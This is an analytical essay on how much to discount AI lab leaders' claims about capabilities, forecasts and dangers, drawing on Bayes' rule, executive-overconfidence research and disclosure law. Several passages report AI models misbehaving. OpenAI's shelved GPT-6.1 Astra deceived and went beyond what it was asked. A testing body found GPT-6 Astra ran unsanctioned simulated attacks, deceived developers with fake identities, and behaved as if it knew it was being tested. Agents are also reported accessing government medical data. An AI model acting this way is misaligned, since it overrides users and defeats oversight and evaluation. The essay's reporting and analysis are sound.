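OpenAI's founders wrote to one another that they had worded their launch announcement to attract researchers, which is the most direct evidence for any of the six explanations. The GPT-2 announcement also ended with a note about hiring. Recruiting explains the later cases less well, because Altman addressed his claims about GPT-5 to customers, and Google's video and Meta's score advertised products.

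Recruiting is also hard to separate from sincere belief as a motive, because a mission attracts people who share it. Amodei published his September 2026 essay a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. The essay could have helped keep colleagues who agreed with Coxon, but Amodei had worried about an AI arms race since at least 2017, so he might have written it anyway. Testing the recruiting explanation would require data on whether leaders talk more about the mission when they are short of researchers, which the eight cases don't include.

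### Consistency over time and in private

If leaders sincerely believe what they say, their claims should stay much the same over the years and across audiences. Reversals that follow a company's interests, or private doubts about a public warning, would be evidence against sincerity.

Amodei does best on this test. He took the danger seriously in 2013, called it a serious but unlikely outcome in 2017, and became more alarmed as the systems improved. Anthropic also gave officials a date he had already made public. When it told the White House in March 2025 to expect powerful AI by early 2027, it cited his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Redwood Research pointed out. But he gave later dates in an interview the same month. He also told Benioff that his forecast about code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic when only some teams had reached the 90% he had predicted. He seems sincere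 about where AI is going but less careful in describing his own record.

Altman's fear of superhuman AI also dates from before OpenAI, and his emails to Musk match his public writing of the time. He has been much less consistent about what to do. He asked for licences in 2023, called prior approval disastrous in 2025 and asked for testing before release in 2026. Musk has predicted for years that AGI is about a year away, which is some evidence that he believes it but not that he is right.

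Sutskever's private forecasts were as bold as anything the founders told the public. In OpenAI's published emails, no founder privately dismisses a danger he warned about in public, though the parties to the lawsuit chose much of what was published. Coxon said that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. Sincere belief explains the long-term warnings better than any other explanation, but it can't explain Google's video, because Google knew that Gemini had not heard or watched anything live.

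### Errors in both directions

Sincerely uncertain people should be wrong in both directions, as outside forecasters were. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was too high on a programming test and too low on both a hacking test and OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. On OSWorld, the median forecast was 60%, and the best model scored 72.6%.

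Lab leaders as a group also err both ways, but each tends to err in one direction. Musk's missed dates were all too early, LeCun's claims were too sceptical, and most of Amodei's missed deadlines were too early by months. Altman comes closest to erring both ways. ChatGPT's success surprised him, his forecast about agents was too early, and his forecast about novel insights was right. Uncertainty alone would not make the same person repeat the same kind of error, so something else must be pushing most of these leaders one way.

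Disagreement between leaders isn't a sign of bad faith, because people with no AI company to promote disagree just as much. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of a 2024 essay on the approach of AGI, collected predictions people had made by early 2026 of when AGI would arrive.

| Forecaster | AGI date or probability |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | By the end of 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | About 50% by 2030 |
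| Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record | About 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | About a decade away |

Both company leaders expected AGI sooner than the outsiders did. Hassabis was much closer to them than Musk was.

Uncertainty clearly fits the research acceleration case. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Uncertainty explains why the estimates differed so much, but not why the two versions of Anthropic's August report differed.

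### Optimists at the top

People who doubt AGI rarely start AGI companies, so the people who do will tend to expect too much, even if each one reports their beliefs honestly. Research on chief executives in other industries suggests that this bias is common and that companies select for it.

The standard measure of executive overconfidence comes from *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004), a study of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Chief executives receive stock options, which are rights to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Their salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious executive would use the options and sell the shares once the price had risen enough. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they kept holding the options, in some cases until they expired after about ten years. On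 average, these executives' shares did not significantly beat the S&P 500 index, which suggests they weren't holding on because they knew something the market didn't.

"CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment" models how an executive's optimism changes spending. Suppose an executive overestimates the return on every investment by a fraction Δ. Ignoring interest, a well-informed executive invests until the last dollar brings back one dollar, while the overconfident one continues until it brings back only 1/(1+Δ). If Δ is 25%, that is 80 cents, so the company spends too much whenever it has the cash. If it has to sell shares to invest, the executive thinks the market undervalues them and invests less. The data fit this model, because investment rose and fell more closely with a company's cash under overconfident executives than under others, especially in companies that depended on selling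 shares.

AI companies have sold enormous amounts of equity, but this doesn't show that lab leaders are well calibrated. The model predicts that overconfident executives will be reluctant to sell equity, but it assumes that outside investors value the company correctly. If investors are as optimistic as the founder, the founder has no reason to avoid selling.

Investors may well share founders' optimism. *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders who ran S&P 1500 companies with hired CEOs. The founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors. They were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that were too high, and their use of stock options implied that they thought their companies were undervalued. Investors appeared not to notice the bias. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all helped to found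 the companies they are known for, so this is the closest available comparison, though none of them held a position like that of an ordinary listed company's founder when they made most of these claims.

Promotion, like founding, can select for overconfident leaders. *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) found that senior executives whom the option measure classed as overconfident were more likely to become chief executive. Mature, low-risk companies that might need a new strategy tended to choose them, and these companies then gained value and innovated more efficiently. A board may therefore want an optimist, but the optimism that helps the company can also make its leader's forecasts unreliable.

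Researchers disagree about whether holding stock options too long is a sign of overconfidence in executives. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compared option holding with detailed personality assessments and found that executives who held too long had many traits associated with overconfidence. *Does CEOs' holding of vested options measure overconfidence?* followed executives from one company to another and rejected the measure because company and market conditions largely drove their decisions. That objection does not affect Lee and colleagues' findings on tweets and earnings forecasts.

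Executives are also overconfident, which is different from being too optimistic. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, collected over ten years more than 13,300 executive forecasts of stock market returns. The ranges that executives thought had an 80% chance of containing the result did so only 36% of the time. The executives who were worst at this also gave ranges that were too narrow for their own companies. Amodei moved in the better direction between 2025 and 2026, when he kept roughly the same dates for powerful AI but cut his confidence in them from 70 or 80% to about 50%.

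Nobody can yet apply the option measure properly to the lab leaders, because it needs years of trading in a listed company's shares. This research would predict the one-sided errors in their forecasts, but salespeople who exaggerated on purpose would make the same errors. Sutskever's private forecasts favour honest optimism over deliberate exaggeration.

### What the press repeats

Some of the exaggeration comes from people quoting the leaders. Headline writers kept only "kind of sucks" from Altman's balanced remark about GPT-4, and many people who repeated Amodei's forecast about code dropped his "may".

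Critics and academics also overstate claims. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) quotes Altman's claim to be "confident" that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as an example of people saying that AGI is imminent, but his sentence gave no date. The paper's point about jobs is better supported, as it cites a 2026 review that found little evidence of economy-wide job losses caused by AI.

*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) traces how news stories spread excitement and fear after ChatGPT's release. It quotes Altman asking for global licences for "superdangerous, superhigh-potential technology" and concludes that inventors and chief executives don't trust their own products to be safe for society. But Altman had limited his remark to systems at "the absolute frontier" whose abilities nobody yet knew, and the chatbot people were using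 was not one of them.

Ratings of leaders' predictions also depend on which statements are counted. AI Forecast Ledger, which collects the loudest predictions, had recorded only one correct forecast by August 2026, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. Todd, by contrast, found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Much of the gap between these results could come from which statements each collected.

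The press is not solely to blame for dropped qualifications, because an experienced speaker knows which part of a sentence will be repeated. OpenAI briefed reporters on GPT-2 under embargo, and Altman chose to use the phrase "PhD-level expert" in a press briefing. A leader who repeatedly sees qualifications dropped and keeps phrasing claims the same way is partly responsible for the shortened version.

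### Which way each kind of claim leans

Lab leaders inflate capability claims mostly when launching something. They play down models already in use, which helps sell the next one but is often fair. They tend to predict new abilities months too early, or years too early in Musk's case, and their forecasts about jobs have so far been less accurate still. Ordinary selling best explains the inflated launch claims, and sincere optimism best explains the forecasts.

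Lab leaders speak freely about AI's dangers to the world but are more reassuring about a particular model or incident that could bring them duties or blame. OpenAI asked senators to introduce licensing after telling European officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet, while Anthropic played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. A general warning carries little risk for the speaker, but a specific admission can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. The main exception is Mythos, whose dangerous skill was also one that Anthropic could sell.

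OpenAI makes more extreme claims than the other companies in both directions, which fits VandeHei's description of Altman, taken from Roose's book, as a gifted salesman with an unshakable belief in scaling (making models better by making them bigger). Anthropic is alarmed and fairly consistent, but its reports have been too reassuring about its own thresholds. At Meta, Zuckerberg said little about danger while his staff inflated a score.

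Hassabis gives the most cautious dates of the four main forecasters. Roose describes him as a scientist who doubted that scaling would work and never wanted a race, which would explain his caution. So would Google's income, because he doesn't have to persuade investors that AGI is near in order to fund his laboratory. Google still staged the Gemini video, so we can't infer from one leader's cautious forecast that his company's product launches are honest.

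## How much to discount what a lab leader says

A statement is evidence for a claim only so far as the speaker would be less likely to make it if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, turns this into arithmetic. A listener starts with prior odds, which are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, judged before the leader speaks. The odds afterwards are:

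posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the leader would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a chief executive announces on launch day that a new model is the best in the world at programming. The numbers here are invented. Before the announcement, a listener gives this a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. An executive with the best model would make the claim perhaps 95% of the time. An executive with the second-best model could usually find a test where that model comes first, and would make the same claim perhaps 80% of the time. The announcement therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the chance only from 25% to 28%.

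On the same numbers, the listener would learn much more from silence than from a boast. An executive with the best model stays quiet 5% of the time and one without it 20% of the time, so silence cuts the chance that the lab has the best model from 25% to about 8%. Repeating the boast adds little evidence. Ten boasts would raise the chance to about two-thirds if each were independent, but the same incentive produces all ten.

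### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after a Wall Street Journal story earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too prone to deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). People had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

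Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener initially gave a 20% chance to the claim that OpenAI's tests had found a serious problem. If the problem was real, OpenAI might still have patched the model or delayed it quietly, so suppose it would shelve the model and give this explanation 30% of the time. If there was no such problem, suppose it would do the same 3% of the time, perhaps to hide a disappointing model behind a flattering reason. OpenAI's actions are then 10 times as likely if the problem was real, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, and the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

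A ratio near 10 depends on how much the decision hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event, and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI was trying to excite investors, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay probably lasted only weeks. If that halves the ratio to 5, the chance is 56%.

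The starting point matters as much as the ratio. On the same day, AISI, the British government's testing body, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. A listener who had read this might start at 50% for its successor, and a ratio of 10 would raise that to 91%.

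These figures don't measure whether OpenAI generally puts safety before sales. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so even a company that cared only about revenue might have held it back.

### Capability claims

Readers learn almost nothing about a model from adjectives. Ray reports that OpenAI had called the Astra model "state-of-the-art" in six areas, from web browsing to science. A company can justify that phrase with just one test in each area on which its model came first, and a company with dozens of tests to choose from can usually find one.

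Reported test scores are more reliable than a leader's broader statements. Chan thinks that specific claims about scores are almost always correct, but that readers infer too much from them. Google's PaLM model, for example, scored 69.6% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 65% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Yet people generally came to regard PaLM as worse for most purposes. It was weaker at coding and mathematics, and asking it to reason step by step, which usually improves a model's results, often made them worse. Chan treats gaps of less than one percentage point as meaningless, especially when every model already scores well.

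It is therefore better to wait for an independent test of the version customers can use, with the setup stated. The setup can matter more than the choice of model, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Chan also suggests keeping a personal set of problems that current models can't solve and trying them on each new release. For someone who wants a model for one kind of work, this may be more useful than any published score.

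Waiting is harder when the model is unreleased. Then the best substitute is the kind of outside access that Anthropic gave to Mythos.

### Forecasts

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. Suppose a lab leader says in January 2027 that within six months AI will be able to finish a week-long software project alone. The rule puts this between July 2027 and July 2028. A manager could still reasonably hire programmers on one-year contracts, because the ability may well arrive only after the contracts end, and companies will need time to adopt it.

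The rule could mean that predicted events take up to three times as long as stated, or that they happen up to a year late. These readings give very different answers for longer horizons. In March 2025 Anthropic forecast powerful AI for late 2026 or early 2027, roughly two years ahead. On the first reading it could arrive as late as 2030 or 2031, and on the second as late as early 2028. Six-month forecasts can't show which reading is right, because both give the same answer for them.

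The rule applies to AI's abilities, not to their effects on the economy. A forecast about jobs depends on employers as well as on AI, so the changes it predicts can come years later still.

If AI research now runs at twice its earlier speed, progress that would have taken six to 18 months takes three to nine, and a leader who says "six months" may instead be too cautious. But a leader who expects the acceleration has probably already allowed for it, so a listener who halves the forecast would count it twice.

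A forecaster's record should also change the likelihood ratio. If Musk would predict AGI within a year whether or not it was coming, his next such forecast has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change a listener's odds.

### Danger claims and reassurances

A danger claim deserves more belief if it goes against the speaker's interests, if outsiders confirm it, and if the speaker asks for something an honest person would want. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows why listeners should recheck the first test as events unfold. On 18 August it said it was pausing some model work after finding that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two leading labs as diverging while both prepared to list their shares. The pause looked expensive, but OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 16 days later. Listeners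 who had given the August announcement a lot of weight should then have given it less, though the company had used the time to add protections.

On release day OpenAI said that the model had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This statement warns of danger but also advertises the model's abilities. OpenAI also said that the new protections were good enough. That claim matters most to the public and is the hardest to check.

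OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on outside alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, a safety lab. Outside tests are much better evidence than the company's opinion, but the company's own document is not the best place to read about them, because the company chooses what to emphasize. AISI published its own report on the model's simulated attacks 25 days after the release.

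Requests are easier to judge when the speaker says what they will do themselves. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that slows its own models. A company trying only to sell would not volunteer this much. But OpenAI has promised only to advocate, which requires little of the company until the approaches exist. Asking regulators to test one's own models first is a stronger sign of sincerity than asking the whole industry to behave responsibly.

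Reassurances about safety need the same discount as boasts, though listeners tend to accept them as modesty. If a model is safe, its maker will say so almost every time. If it is somewhat dangerous, the maker may still call it safe most of the time, out of self-interest or because its tests missed the danger. The reassurance is therefore barely more likely when the model is safe, so, like a boast, it is weak evidence. Users refute a false boast within hours, but a false reassurance may go unrefuted until an accident, which can harm people who never bought the product.

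Axios reported that days before OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. About a month later, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down. A company can trust its own safeguards and still fear the race, but the August reassurance was a poor guide to how worried Amodei would soon sound. Companies can also reassure by saying nothing. Jackson reports that when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

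Outside tests support a boast about a model's abilities better than a reassurance about its behaviour. A model can't solve a problem that is beyond it, so a high score proves the ability. Good behaviour in a test proves less, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation. The finding was still alarming, because the model attacked anyway, including targets it had described as real in its reasoning.

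### What a false statement costs the speaker

Penalties make a false statement less likely, which lowers the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The table orders settings by how much a lab leader has to fear, from least to most.

| Setting | Main penalty for a false statement | What usually escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and podcasts | Lost reputation, or a fraud case if the speaker misleads investors | Opinions, vague praise, forecasts |
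| System cards | In California, a civil penalty of up to $1 million for misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Boasts about general ability, reasonable mistakes |
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution, with up to five years in prison | Opinions, forecasts, honest mistakes |
| Securities filings | Investor lawsuits, fines and sometimes criminal charges | Sincere opinions with a fair basis, generic warnings |

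A post can lead to legal penalties. In 2018 Musk tweeted that he had secured the funding to take his car company Tesla private. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, sued, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each. Investors could act on his claim about funding and the regulator could check it, whereas a claim that AGI is near can't be checked in the same way.

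Altman was under oath when he called for AI licensing at a Senate hearing in 2023. To convict a witness of lying to Congress, prosecutors must prove that he knew his statement was false. That would be hard to do for "My worst fear is that we cause significant harm", which describes a feeling, so the oath is almost no extra reason to believe it. The oath would be a much stronger reason to believe an answer about whether a company had run a particular test.

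The law is strictest about a prospectus, the document a company publishes when it offers shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement containing the prospectus misstated an important fact or misled readers by leaving one out. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them, and the company has few defences. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, so they have reason to question the founder's claims. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If a court found its registration statement false or misleading, an investor who had sold at $60 could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause.

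Forecasts normally get more legal protection. A 1995 law protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts if they are labeled as forecasts and carry meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove the company knew they were false. This protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, though courts may still excuse a forecast in that prospectus if specific warnings accompany it. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis.

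Anthropic's prospectus therefore deserved more weight than Amodei's interviews. That may help explain why the company changed its wording on AI-accelerated research five days after METR published its assessment. Now that Anthropic is listed, the 1995 shield can cover its forecasts, so the same statement on an investor call next year will be slightly weaker evidence than it was in the prospectus.

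American regulators have punished false claims about AI, but mostly factual claims by small companies. In March 2024 the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways that they did not. The SEC calls this "AI-washing". In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he told investors AI was making purchases that workers overseas completed. Nobody is likely to face such a case for predicting AGI too early, because the regulator would have to show that the speaker didn't believe the prediction.

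California enacted SB 53, a law aimed at the labs themselves, on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework, as WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains. A system card can satisfy the law's reporting duty, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so documents the labs used to publish voluntarily now have some legal weight.

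The ban exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. This exception would probably cover a summary that was carelessly rosier than the evidence, such as Anthropic's August sentence about the factor of two. Legislators added the exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic was earning about $1 million every eight minutes in September 2026, so the embarrassment of being found in violation would hurt it more than the fine.

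*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state cannot verify whether companies keep their commitments. SB 53's ban on false statements works only if somebody can discover that they are false, so the law depends heavily on employees reporting what they know, which it protects. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies will avoid the subject because saying nothing is safest. That would make frank warnings rarer, and a lab's silence would no longer suggest that it had little to report.

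### Boilerplate and missing risks

The penalties in securities law also encourage warnings that carry little information. A company can get into trouble for omitting a risk but rarely for listing one that never arrives, so its lawyers list as many as they can. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* examines more than 30,000 annual filings to the SEC and finds that the share warning of AI risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Some 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. They may well face real risks from other people's AI, but a warning that thousands of companies include does little to distinguish one from another.

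Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to measure how much of this is boilerplate. They used a language model to sort passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 companies listed in Britain. A passage counted as boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A substantive passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete details, such as named systems, controls or money set aside.

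| British annual reports | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention AI as a risk | 2.8% | 41.2% |
| Discuss AI risk substantively | not given | 4.3% |

Only about one in ten of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI risk discussed it substantively. The method probably understates the share a little, because it gave each report the rating that most of its passages earned, so one detailed paragraph among several vague ones would not count. Only seven reports in the whole collection described a harm that AI had already caused. Some companies presumably had no incidents, but AI was in wide use by then, and it is much easier to publish a general warning than to admit a specific harm.

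Companies that build AI are also selective about which risks they acknowledge. *Unmitigated?* found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in its sample acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Almost no company in the sample, developer or not, mentioned competitive pressure to release AI before it is safe, which 272 experts had ranked among the most severe risks. The sample came from the largest listed companies in December 2025, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which often discuss both misalignment and competitive pressure. It does include the technology giants, whose leaders' public calm matches the omissions in their companies' documents.

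Rules can improve disclosure. According to the study of SEC filings, companies under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators demanded more, although researchers still disagree about whether the extra text was any better. For now, a specific warning in a filing, like Anthropic's about its research threshold, deserves attention, but a general one deserves almost none.

### What redactions hide

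According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 lets a company redact parts of its published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to justify the redactions. Those reasons are legitimate, but they also cover most of what an outsider would need to check a claim about an unreleased model.

A reader can't tell from a redaction which way the hidden evidence points. Anthropic would have had reason to black out data about its research methods whether the data showed progress at 1.3 times the old rate or 3 times, so the redaction has a likelihood ratio near 1. Readers should stay as uncertain as before rather than assume the worst. METR read Anthropic's report in full, but a redacted report that no outsider has read in full should count as little more than the company's word.

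Some of the most important information never reaches the public, even in redacted form. About every three months, large developers have to send a California state agency an assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These assessments cover the systems outsiders know least about, but the public benefits from them only if the agency has the staff to understand them and act.

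### The danger of discounting too much

People who have heard many inflated claims may start to treat every warning as a sales pitch. Doing so would have misled them about Claude Mythos and AI-written code at Anthropic.

Fully distrusting a speaker means giving their claim a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the listener's earlier belief unchanged and doesn't justify moving towards the opposite belief. Suppose that in April 2026 a software company thought there was a 5% chance that AI would soon find serious flaws in its product. Extra security staff would cost $1 million and prevent a loss of $50 million, so hiring them was worthwhile at any chance above 2%. These numbers are invented, but disasters often cost this much more than the precautions against them.

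Then Anthropic announced Mythos. If the company gave the warning a ratio of 2, the chance rose to almost 10%. Even if it ignored the warning, the chance was still 5%, which was high enough to justify hiring the staff. The company would have been right to do nothing only if the ratio was below about 0.4, meaning Anthropic was at least two and a half times as likely to announce such a danger when it didn't exist as when it did.
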